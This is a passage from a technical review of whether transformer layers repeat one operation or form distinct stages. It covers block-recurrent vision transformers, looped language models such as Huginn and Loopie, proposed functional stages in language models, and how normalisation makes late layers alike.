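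Csordás and colleagues note from earlier work that language models also usually tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers, except near the two ends of the network. Such swaps only weakly test whether order matters, because two steps ten layers apart stay in the right order.

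## Can one repeated layer replace a run of similar layers?

If a run of similar layers repeats one operation, a single layer applied repeatedly should be able to replace it. This largely works in vision transformers, where a copy that repeats only two or three distinct layers keeps most of a twelve-layer model's classification accuracy but does worse on finer-grained tasks. In language models, a second pass through the same layers can improve the model nearly as much as adding new layers, but further passes help much less.

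### The block-recurrent hypothesis

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared each token's hidden states across the layers of many such models and found clear runs of layers with similar states. Since similar states don't imply similar functions, they also tested a stronger claim, the block-recurrent hypothesis ("block" is their word for a layer). The hypothesis is that a few distinct layers, each applied several times in a row, can replace all the layers in a trained vision transformer.

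Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the hidden states for image $x$ after $\ell$ layers. The hypothesis holds to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every depth $\ell$, there are layers $B_1,\dots,B_k$, with $k$ much smaller than $\ell$, and repetition counts $n_1,\dots,n_k$ that add up to $\ell$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\big\lVert f_\ell(x) - \big(B_k^{(n_k)}\circ\cdots\circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x)\big\rVert_F\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

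where $B^{(n)}$ means applying $B$ $n$ times. The rewritten network has fewer parameters but still runs $\ell$ layers, so it saves no computation. It must also match the original's states at every depth, which rules out a copy that does all the work in one powerful layer. However, the definition sets no value for $\varepsilon$, and every network satisfies it if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The hypothesis is therefore only as strong as the best copy anyone can build.

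### Finding the runs

To build a copy, Jacobs and colleagues first had to decide which layers should share weights. Their max-cut algorithm takes the table $S$ of average cosine similarities between layers and gives a run from layer $i$ to layer $j$ the score

$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{(j-i+1)^2}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq}$$

which is the average similarity inside that square of the heatmap. It then finds the division into $k$ consecutive runs with the highest total score.

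Suppose layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do layers 3 and 4, and all other pairs have 0.4. Cutting after layer 2 gives two runs that score 0.95 each, for a total of 1.90. Cutting after layer 1 gives scores of 1 and 0.71, for a total of 1.71, so the algorithm cuts after layer 2. It always returns the number of runs requested, even if the heatmap is a smooth band with no edges, so the cuts alone are not evidence of stages.

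They do carry some information, though. On CIFAR-100, copies of a vision transformer that used these cuts were often more than one standard deviation more accurate than copies that used random cuts.

### Training a copy to match every layer

The main test used the twelve-layer base version of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. When set to three runs, the algorithm grouped layers 1 to 7, 8 to 10, and 11 and 12. Jacobs and colleagues then trained one new layer to replace each run, the same size as an original layer, and called the resulting network Raptor.

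The simplest way to train a repeated layer is teacher forcing, in which the layer receives the original network's state at one depth and learns to predict the state at the next. The copy with three distinct layers reached only 3.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when trained this way. In use, each step starts from the copy's own previous output, so small errors build up, which did not happen during training.

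The researchers therefore combined two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forced}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}$$

The second term compares the states when the copy runs on its own outputs. The researchers lowered $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0 during the first 5 of 20 passes through the training images, which raised accuracy to 72.7 per cent. They then gave each new layer the number of the original layer it was imitating. A small network turned this number into scaling factors for the layer's attention result, feed-forward result and output, which added 2.5 percentage points. Giving extra weight to the image's classifier token added another 1.5 points. Joining the separately trained layers and training them together raised accuracy to 82.4 per cent, and adjusting the final classifier raised it to 83.0 per cent.

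### Good classification, weaker detail

For the final comparison, Jacobs and colleagues froze each network and trained linear readouts for three tasks. The segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap with the true ones, and the depth error measures mistakes in estimated distance.

| Network | Distinct layers | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
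| Raptor | 2 | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, base | 12 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2, small | 12 | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |

A copy with only two distinct layers keeps 96 per cent of the original's classification accuracy but only 83 per cent of its segmentation score. Segmentation depends on the state of each patch, so the copy probably loses local detail that matters less for naming the main object.

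The small DINOv2 model has roughly as many parameters as Raptor. Its layers are half as wide, so each has about a quarter of the weights, and all twelve together have about as many weights as three of Raptor's. Raptor classifies images better than the small model but does worse on segmentation and depth estimation, and it needs about four times as much computation.

Raptor's hidden states mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with DINOv2's. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, far larger than the typical angle between the hidden states of neighbouring layers in a language model. Raptor's states therefore roughly follow DINOv2's but don't match them closely.

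### What a successful copy can show

A single repeated layer can reproduce the states produced by a run of layers even if those layers compute different functions. Suppose one layer adds (1, 0) to every state and the next adds (0, 1), so that (0, 0) becomes (1, 0) and then (1, 1). A repeated layer can produce the same sequence by adding (1, 0) when the first coordinate is 0 and (0, 1) when it is 1. It only has to match the original layers on the states that occur at each depth, and those states can indicate how many layers have already been applied. Raptor's task is even easier because it also receives the layer number.

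Training is also not necessarily what makes a network easy to copy. In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that Raptor reconstructed the hidden states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Removing the residual connections from an untrained network made the reconstruction only slightly worse. An untrained network has no learned operation to repeat, so the ease of copying must come partly from the architecture. In a network trained for too long, Raptor reconstructed the classifier token well until the network began to overfit, then did worse.

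Raptor therefore shows that a few layers, applied repeatedly, can do most of what DINOv2's twelve layers do, but not that DINOv2 itself repeats an operation.

### Swapping the original layers

Intervening on the original weights is a more direct test. Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 with other layers from the same network. Accuracy held up when the substitutes came from the same run of layers and collapsed when they came from a different run.

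This is the best evidence that the runs are related to function, but it has two weaknesses. First, layers in the same run are closer together in depth, so distance could explain part of the contrast. A fairer test would compare two substitutes equally far from the layer they replace, one from inside its run and one from outside. Second, residual networks often tolerate losing a layer, so a substitute may preserve accuracy merely because it does no harm. If deleting the layer worked equally well, the swap would not show that the two layers do the same job.

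Jacobs and colleagues also looked for signs of convergence. If a run repeats an operation that improves an estimate, small disturbances should fade. When they added a small random vector to a state, the state's direction on average moved back towards the undisturbed path. But the states also grew longer with depth, which would shrink the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states even if no layer corrected the disturbance. For example, a disturbance of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees. If the state then doubles in length along its original direction and the disturbance stays the same, the angle falls to about 3 degrees.

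### Making layers easier to replace

Training a network with stochastic depth, which switches off each layer at random with a fixed probability, can make the network easier to copy. A layer may then receive its input from different earlier layers at different training steps. Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with different probabilities, excluding those of 0.7 and above because training became erratic. As the probability rose, the layers became more similar, and Raptor reconstructed their states more accurately. Both the original networks and the copies also classified images better.

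Across these networks, higher similarity went with better reconstruction. This supports using similarity to predict which networks a repeated layer can imitate. The correlation is weaker evidence about the layers' function, since small updates alone make the next state easy to predict.

### One layer, trained from scratch

A network that repeats its layers from the start of training avoids the problems of copying. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, replaced all the layers of a vision transformer with a single one. Only the parts that turn patches into tokens and the final classifier stayed separate. They trained repeated and ordinary versions in the same way on ImageNet, with the same number of layer applications and therefore equal computation:

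| Width | Layer applications | Distinct layers: accuracy (%) | One layer: accuracy (%) | Distinct layers: parameters (millions) | One layer: parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2 | 68.1 | 22.0 | 2.5 |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9 | 77.9 | 86.6 | 8.6 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 304.3 | 14.6 |

At the two larger widths, separate weights raise accuracy by a percentage point or less, perhaps partly because the ordinary models gain little from extra parameters on ImageNet. Going from 22.0 to 86.6 million parameters raises their accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the dataset may be too small to show the benefit of more weights.

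The narrow network needs separate layers much more. Raising the number of repetitions from 12 to 18 barely helped, but widening the network did. With twelve applications at the same width, a single repeated layer scored ten points below twelve distinct layers. Two distinct layers reached 72.9 per cent, four reached 76.4, and six, each used twice, reached 78.1, almost as good as twelve.

With about 8.7 million parameters in each network, a single wide layer applied twelve times reached 77.9 per cent, and twelve narrow layers reached 74.7 per cent. The comparison gives repetition an advantage, because the wide network performs roughly ten times as much computation.

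The same weights can perform different functions at different steps. When Byra and colleagues stopped the repeated network early, accuracy stayed low for about the first six steps and then rose sharply. Attention to the main object peaked around the middle steps and weakened while classification was still improving. Images generated to activate particular neurons tended to show simple textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later ones.

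A pruning experiment tested whether these differences matter. The researchers split each weight matrix into separate directions and removed the least important ones. With 60 per cent of the directions removed from the matrix that determines what attention passes between tokens, accuracy was about 54 per cent when they chose the directions separately for each step, and about 23 per cent when they removed the same directions at every step. Applying the step-specific choices to the wrong steps also did more harm than applying them to the right ones.

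The network doesn't need the step number to behave this way. Adding a learned signal for each step raised accuracy only from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent. The hidden state alone evidently contains enough information about the layer's progress, as in the example with two coordinates. CKA between steps also fell gradually as the steps got farther apart, much as it does between distinct layers. As in ALBERT, the representation keeps changing even though every step uses the same weights.

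### Repetition in models for tables

Tabular foundation models predict a missing column from rows with known answers, without retraining for each new table. *Is One Layer Enough?* examined six of them and found visible blocks of similar layers in four. Running a trained layer a second time slightly improved predictions in some cases, which is consistent with the layer refining an estimate. But the models were generally sensitive to swapping layers, so their layers weren't freely interchangeable.

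The researchers then trained three versions of a small model called nanoTabPFN. One had six distinct layers, another had one layer used once, and the third had one layer used up to six times. The version that repeated its layer performed almost identically to the six-layer version, with about a fifth of the parameters and the same amount of computation. The version that used its layer once did clearly worse, so these predictions need several steps, but the steps can apparently share weights. The experiment was small, and all three versions performed worse than the best tabular models. The researchers also didn't test whether one layer could replace a similarity block in the larger models.

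### Language models with a repeated middle

Looped language models usually repeat a group of layers instead of a single one. The best-known design is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). It has two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. This layout follows ordinary language models, whose first and last layers differ from the rest.

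The opening layers turn the text into a vector $e$ for each token. The repeated group $R$ then updates a state that starts as random noise:

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

Each pass receives $e$ again, just as each step of gradient descent needs the data as well as the current estimate. The number of passes varied randomly during training, averaging 32, or 132 layer applications.

Repeating layers doesn't guarantee that a model learns to iterate. In one failed training run, the model ignored the incoming state, and its perplexity was the same after 1 pass as after 32. The successful model's accuracy on easy science questions rose from 34.9 per cent after 1 pass to 57.2 after 4, 66.1 after 8, 68.4 after 16 and 69.9 after 32. These shrinking gains are consistent with an estimate approaching its final value. In small tests, giving the layers the pass number prevented the model from working with more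 passes than it had seen in training, although a similar signal helped Raptor.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparison model that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model, Huginn, scored 48.8 per cent on HellaSwag against the comparison model's 37.3, and its GSM8K score was about five times as high. The two models had the same number of parameters, but training Huginn used nearly as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, so the gains could come from the extra computation alone.

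### How much another pass is worth

*SMELT* (2026) notes that most studies of looped models compare models with equal parameter counts, which doesn't separate any benefit of the design from the benefit of more computation. *Looped Transformers*, a November 2026 survey by Le, Doan and colleagues, adds that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to tell when repetition helps.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept computation equal by giving every model 20 layer applications. Two opening and two closing layers stayed separate. The 16 applications in between came from 16 distinct layers used once, 8 used twice, 4 used four times or 2 used eight times. From 116 training runs, the researchers estimated an effective parameter count:

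$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters used once, and $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number used $r$ times. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeated layers would be as good as distinct ones, and if it were 0, repeating layers would bring no benefit. The estimate of $\varphi$ was 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A 410-million-parameter model that used its middle layers four times was about as good as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but needed as much training compute as one with a billion.

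Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, used the same architecture in nearly 600 runs but fitted a formula in which the benefit levels off. The table shows how many distinct copies of the repeated layers a given number of passes is worth, calculated from the two formulas:

| Passes | Schwethelm and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
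| 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

In the second formula, any number of passes is equivalent to at most 3.04 copies. The two studies' results differ most for the second pass, perhaps because the studies make different comparisons. Schwethelm and colleagues held the number of layer applications fixed, whereas in the other study an extra pass also made the network deeper. The ordinary models in that study had only 8 to 16 layers, so some of the benefit of an extra pass may have come from the added depth.

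Even with the more favourable estimate, Xiong and colleagues found that models without looping make the best use of computation when model size can vary. Models that pass through the looped layers twice came close. A looped model with 344 million parameters used 8 per cent more computation than an ordinary model with 471 million and reached a slightly lower loss, 2.36 against 2.37.

These values also depend on how information moves between passes and how the models are trained. Schwethelm and colleagues raised $\varphi$ to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel residual streams between passes. $\varphi$ fell to 0.38 when they updated the weights using only the later passes.

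### Repeating each layer in place

The closest language-model test of whether one layer can replace a run is Loopie, from *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It applies each layer twice before moving to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). If neighbouring layers need similar functions, this should work better than repeating the whole stack (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3). In a 6-billion-parameter model, repeating the whole stack was slightly better for about the first 1.2 trillion training tokens, and repeating each layer was better after that.

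A 20-billion-parameter Loopie with 27 distinct layers also overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model with 48, about 600 billion tokens into training on 800 billion. Gao and colleagues matched the two by training time. They estimated that Loopie did about 1.42 times as much computation, which fit into the same time because Loopie needed less memory. They stopped at two passes because the benefit of each further pass fell quickly.

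Loopie's second pass may not use the same weights as its first. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks and uses a few for each token. *SMELT* describes earlier work in which looped models benefited from using different networks on each pass. Because the networks can differ between passes, Loopie is a less strict test of whether one function can replace two layers.

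### Why language models lose more than image models

*Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) compared language and vision tasks directly. With equal computation, its improved looped design still had a higher loss than an ordinary model on language, but a comparable or lower loss on three vision tasks.

One possible reason is that language models need many separate weights to store facts. When Geiping and colleagues supplied a relevant fact with each question in a science test, Huginn's score rose from 38.2 to 49.2 per cent, and its gap with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 roughly halved. If so, distinct layers matter partly because they hold different information, even if they process it in similar ways. But Schwethelm and colleagues found that sharing weights reduced performance less on questions about facts than on text in general, which counts against storage as the main explanation.

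Repetition may still help with reasoning. *SMELT* cites an earlier study in which looped models predicted text worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation, but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on maths problems or simple reasoning tests, though their models may have been too small to show one.

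## Do the boundaries between runs mark different jobs?

Layers at different depths of a language model do different work, but the boundaries on a similarity map are poor evidence of where the work changes. The first layers and the last few clearly differ from the rest, and some functional tests also show a change about halfway through. Studies that search for boundaries in the hidden states alone usually fix the number in advance, and the model's predictions mostly improve smoothly across the boundaries they report.

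### Four proposed stages

The main proposal for such stages comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy on the top next-token prediction. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

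Lad and colleagues then proposed four functional stages and looked for signs of each in 16 models from five families, including Microsoft's Phi. Some signs involve single feed-forward neurons. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few particular tokens, and a suppression neuron lowers them.

| Stage | Proposed job | Measured signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join the pieces of a word or name | Attention goes mainly to nearby tokens; losing the first layer ruins predictions |
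| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning in context | A classifier reads a word's sense best near the middle; logit-lens predictions stay uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear about halfway and peak at about 85% of depth; logit-lens predictions approach the final one |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely tokens | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; feed-forward updates are longest |

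The damage from deleting the first layer is weak evidence for the first stage. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer works as an extension of the input embedding, so deleting it would give every later layer unfamiliar input, whatever those layers do. They found more specific evidence in Pythia 2.8B, where an early attention head carries information from the first pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece.

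*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested this stage by intervention and found that models join split words mainly in their early layers, in every architecture tested. A simple classifier could predict from the hidden state at that depth whether the joining would succeed, though this was an easy task because it only had to separate the best fifth of the words from the worst fifth.

To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran five consecutive layers twice each. Repeating layers in the second half of a network increased the certainty of the final predictions more than repeating earlier layers did. This fits the idea that late layers sharpen a prediction, but it doesn't distinguish the fourth stage from the third, which also narrows the prediction.

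### A change about halfway through

The deletion tests don't show a boundary between the second and third stages, because the middle layers on both sides tolerate deletion well. The evidence for this boundary comes largely from the logit lens. Its predictions stay uncertain through the first half of the network, although a classifier can already distinguish the senses of "bank" there. Lad and colleagues infer that the model builds features first and uses them for prediction later.

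But the logit lens can miss a prediction that a layer's state encodes in different directions from the final state. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the tuned lens's top prediction matched the model's final one for roughly 20 to 33 per cent of tokens, and this share rose steadily with depth. The logit lens matched only about 1 per cent in the early layers. Some of the early matches may be common words that a trained lens outputs by default, but the steady rise is still evidence against a first half in which the model makes little progress towards a prediction.

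Lad and colleagues' swap experiment gives better evidence of a change. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they swapped neighbouring layers and compared each layer's update with the one it makes in its usual place. During the proposed second stage, when a feed-forward part ran one place early, its update was closer to the replaced layer's usual update than to its own. This is expected under refinement, since the correction should depend more on the current estimate than on which layer makes it. About halfway through, the resemblance to the replaced layer fell sharply. From then on, each layer's feed-forward update stayed close to its usual one and became nearly perpendicular to its neighbours' updates.

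The attention parts were less consistent. In the second half, their updates became more alike in GPT-2 XL but nearly perpendicular in Pythia. Still, the feed-forward result agrees with skip tests by Csordás and colleagues, in which layers' influence on later layers dropped sharply near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. In the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they describe the four stages as a hypothesis.

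### What an edge on a map can support

Lad and colleagues also found similarity blocks in the CKA maps of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, which they take as a sign that neighbouring layers share a type of computation. *CAST* (2025) divides layers into feature extraction, compression and specialisation, and treats the clear CKA boundaries between them as confirmation of "fundamentally different computational operations". *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* also bases its three stages on similarity. In these stages, a model turns words into concepts, reasons independently of language and turns the result back into words.

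ALBERT is a counterexample to this inference, because fine-tuning gave its map a sharp edge even though all its layers share the same weights.

### Two breakpoints by construction

Lombardo and colleagues looked for boundaries in the tuned lens itself. At each layer, the lens has to correct the hidden state before the model's output layer can read it. They found the $k$ directions to which this correction responds most strongly and compared the resulting subspaces at neighbouring layers:

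$$\mathrm{RSS}_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

The $\theta_r$ are the principal angles, which describe how far one subspace tilts away from the other. Two planes in three-dimensional space that share a line and meet at 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so their score is 0.75. Identical subspaces score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0.

In all eight models, the score rose over the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell towards the end. To divide this curve into phases, the researchers smoothed it and cut it at the midpoint. In each half, they drew a straight line between the curve's two ends and placed a breakpoint where the curve lay farthest from the line. On average, the three phases covered 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the layers.

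This procedure returns two breakpoints even for a smooth curve. If $x$ is depth from 0 to 1, the curve $1-|2x-1|^3$ is farthest from its two lines at 0.21 and 0.79. The "phases" would cover 21, 58 and 21 per cent of the depth, almost exactly the measured averages. Lombardo and colleagues also fitted smooth, single-peaked curves to their data, which explained at least 75 per cent of the variation, and over 90 per cent for most models. They count this as support for a rise, a plateau and a fall, but it equally supports a gradual change with no sharp boundary.

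The way the phases grow with depth is more informative, because a curve of fixed shape would stretch evenly. The slopes of the fitted lines give the number of layers that each phase gains when a model has ten more:

| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| OLMo2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| If each phase kept its average share | 2.0 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

Lombardo and colleagues conclude that nearly all the extra layers in deeper Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models go to the middle phase. This holds for Qwen2.5, but OLMo2 fits less well because its first phase grows slightly faster than its average share would predict. In skip tests by Zhang and colleagues, the band of middle layers that later computation depends on was wider in Qwen3-14B than in the shallower Qwen3-4B, which is consistent with the Qwen2.5 result.

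Changing $k$ typically moved the breakpoints by only one to three layers, so they are stable under one kind of measurement, but a different measure might not find them at the same layers. The fall near the output may occur simply because the lens has less to correct as the state gets closer to the final one, and the leading directions of a very small correction may be mostly noise.

The number of directions that the hidden states effectively occupy did peak near the first breakpoint, and updates became up to ten times as long in the last phase. But the lens's accuracy rose smoothly through all three phases in every model. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that they based their functional labels on correlations, not interventions. Their method also can't place a breakpoint at the exact midpoint, where both lines touch the curve. A change of job halfway through, which the swap and skip tests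 suggest, would therefore fall inside the middle phase.

### Boundaries at the quarter points

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) chose the boundaries themselves, defining three phases as the first quarter of the layers, the middle half and the last quarter. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured the cosine between successive layers, usually after averaging the states of all tokens. In GPT-2, the cosines were 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third.

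In a control with random weights, every cosine was above 0.92, so training must have produced the uneven profile. But the control doesn't show that the profile has boundaries at one-quarter and three-quarters. The prompts also had only 5 to 15 tokens, so one massive activation on the first token could dominate the average. The three phases might then mainly show that token's state growing, staying stable and shrinking again. Excluding the first token from the average would test this.

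The paper's own measures of meaning don't all follow the boundaries either. The states of an ambiguous word in two contexts began to separate about 22 per cent of the way through the layers, close to the first boundary, but kept moving apart until the last layer. Prompts from the same category, such as animals, were most distinct from other prompts at layers 17 to 19 of TinyLlama's 22 and layers 23 and 24 of Qwen's 28. Both peaks are in the last phase, although Pandey and colleagues associate this clustering with the middle one. The caption of the figure on ambiguous words attributes one of its values to "mock data", which is a reason for caution about the numbers.

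### Islands of similar structure

In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) compared how layers arrange the tokens within a text. At each layer, they linked every token to the earlier token with the nearest hidden state, then counted how many links differed between two layers. A map of these differences showed groups of similar layers, which they call islands, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

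A clustering algorithm located the borders, but the researchers chose the number of clusters. With three clusters and one exam question as input, the borders came at layers 4 and 18 of 32 in Llama, and at layers 8 and 21 of 28 in Qwen. The second border is therefore at 56 per cent of depth in Llama and 75 per cent in Qwen. The groups of layers also depend on the similarity measure, since CKA gave a different pattern.

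The three clusters were much the same for different questions, so the result is repeatable. The islands still might not have sharp edges, since an algorithm could cut a smooth band in the same place every time. Sakajo and colleagues therefore also measured conductance, roughly the share of a cluster's total similarity that is with layers outside it. If all layers were equally similar, the average for three clusters would be 0.67, as long as none contained more than half the layers. On English exam questions, the link-based measure gave 0.57 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, while plain cosine similarity gave 0.63 and 0.65. The islands are therefore somewhat better separated than groups based on cosines, but far from isolated.

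The upper border coincides with a change in predictions. On the exam questions, the logit lens first showed one of the permitted answers, A to D, at layer 18 in Llama and layer 22 in Qwen. This is the closest match in the three studies between a border found in the hidden states and a change in the predictions a lens decodes from them. The lower borders have no such match. The logit lens also shows only when an answer becomes readable, and the model may compute it earlier.

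Layers on the same island are not interchangeable. Sakajo and colleagues used different similarity measures to choose four layers to remove from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the resulting sets included layers 24, 25 and 26 and differed only in the fourth layer. The score on the maths test GSM8K fell from 70.4 to 57.1 when the fourth was layer 23, to 43.0 when it was layer 27, and to 5.8 when it was layer 31, the model's last layer. All these layers belong to the upper island in the base model.

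### Clear geometry in layers that matter little

Hidden states can also show a distinction most clearly at layers where changing it has little effect. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct separates numbers by digit count. The separation was clearest in the middle and late layers. Altering the direction that carries it changed the model's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5, −0.242 at layer 8 and only 0.018 at layer 16. An early alteration has more layers to spread through, which may account for part of the decline, but not for the reversal at layer 8.

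*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a transformer classifier. The model's representations changed character around the fourth and fifth layers, but the classes became most distinct in the final layers. The paper concludes that the earlier transition is not necessarily where the network establishes meaning.

Interventions can show jobs occurring in order without a sharp boundary between them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models logic problems made up of facts, an expression and a query, and removed parts of the computation layer by layer. In Qwen3-8B, the effects were concentrated in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the expression and late layers for the query. The three distributions overlapped, and the paper treats their order as more meaningful than any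 cut-off between them. The same order appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at different depths. Reordering the problem's parts moved the stages by a few layers and brought them closer together, so their positions depend on the input as well as the network.

*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) describes exploration of several possible outputs in early layers, selection among them in middle layers and refinement in late layers. It offers this as a summary and doesn't claim to have found boundaries between layers. Attention and feed-forward parts can change at different depths, so a sharp change in only one of them would not cleanly separate one group of layers from the next.

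### Refinement inside a stage

Layers can form distinct stages and still work by refinement if they improve one estimate for a while and then start on another. Suppose a state starts at (10, 0, 0). The first three layers move the second coordinate towards 4, each covering half the remaining distance, so it goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5. The next three layers do the same for the third coordinate, so the job changes after the third layer even though every layer refines an estimate.

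The cosines between successive states are 0.98, 0.996, 0.999, 0.98, 0.996 and 0.999. The change of job lowers the cosine only to 0.98, the same as the first step of ordinary refinement. The change is much clearer in the updates, which are parallel within each group and perpendicular across the boundary. In real models the contrast would be fainter, because neighbouring updates are only weakly related.

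*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) gives an example of this combination. It trained transformers on text from a small synthetic grammar whose statistics could be calculated exactly. Early in training, the model used only pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols, and only its first layers were active. Later, the middle layers came to hold the deepest level of the hidden sentence structure, and the second half of the network gradually refined the prediction. This resembles the inside-outside algorithm, which combines words into larger and larger phrases and then passes information back down to individual words. The result shows that training can produce such a division, but the grammar is far simpler than natural language, so large models may not have the same one.

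Causal tracing suggested that Pythia-12B has two groups of layers, one that retrieves facts and one that extracts the answer. These groups could combine stages and refinement in the same way.

### What would count against stages

"Stages" would only be names for parts of a continuous process if every functional measure changed smoothly with depth, or if each measure changed at a different place. The evidence so far is mixed. The accuracy of a trained lens rises smoothly, and the steps of a logic problem overlap, but tests that skip layers or swap feed-forward parts show a fairly sharp change near the middle of some models.

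An average over tokens can change smoothly across layers even if each token goes through distinct stages. If each token switches abruptly from one job to another, but the switch happens anywhere from layer 10 to layer 20 depending on the token, the average will change gradually across those layers. A convincing case against stages would therefore have to show smooth change for individual tokens too.

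A fair search for boundaries would use a method that can return none, which the max-cut algorithm for vision transformers cannot do. It would also compare a smooth curve with a broken one on texts not used to fit either. If a boundary appeared, researchers could test whether it marks a change of job by swapping layers within a run and layers the same distance apart across the boundary. None of the three geometric studies tried this.

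## How do architecture and training change the similarity between layers?

The usual way of normalising a transformer's layers makes its late layers look alike, and several newer designs prevent this. Two of them, hyper-connections and full attention residuals, also gain more from extra depth. But a model with less similar layers doesn't necessarily use its depth better, and some changes to training improve a model while making its layers more alike.

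### Why late updates turn the state less

Most current language models use pre-layer normalisation. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, computes an update from it and adds that update to the original, unscaled state:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

Doubling the length of $h_l$ leaves the update unchanged, so a small update turns the state about half as far. The state normally grows as updates accumulate. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a late layer would need an update about as long as the state itself to overwrite it.

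Late layers could in principle learn to make longer updates. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, describe two obstacles. Weight decay, a standard training penalty, discourages the larger weights that longer updates require. Normalisation also hides the length of each token's state, so a layer can only match its update to the average length. In their ordinary models, among states that pointed in similar directions, lengths were commonly 20 to 30 per cent above or below the group's average. An update that turns a state of average length by 10 degrees would turn a state 25 per cent shorter by 13 degrees and a state 25 per cent longer by 8 degrees.

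Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument using $\sigma_l^2$, the variance of the state's coordinates at layer $l$. Normalisation divides by $\sigma_l$, so a small change in the state affects the update in proportion to $1/\sigma_l$. As the variance grows, the layer comes closer to passing changes in its input through unchanged. Assuming independent, normally distributed states and weights, they find that each layer multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/\sigma_l$, up to constants. They conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

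The exponential upper bound on the variance is much too loose. Multiplying $\sigma_l^2$ by $1 + 1/\sigma_l$ at each layer adds $\sigma_l$ to it, which raises $\sigma_l$ by about 1/2. The variance therefore grows as the square of depth. Updates of fixed length can't make it grow faster, and they reach this rate only if they all point in the same direction. Late layers still approach the identity when the variance grows quadratically. But Sun and colleagues' stronger result, that the network's sensitivity to its input stays bounded however many layers it has, holds only if the variance grows exponentially.

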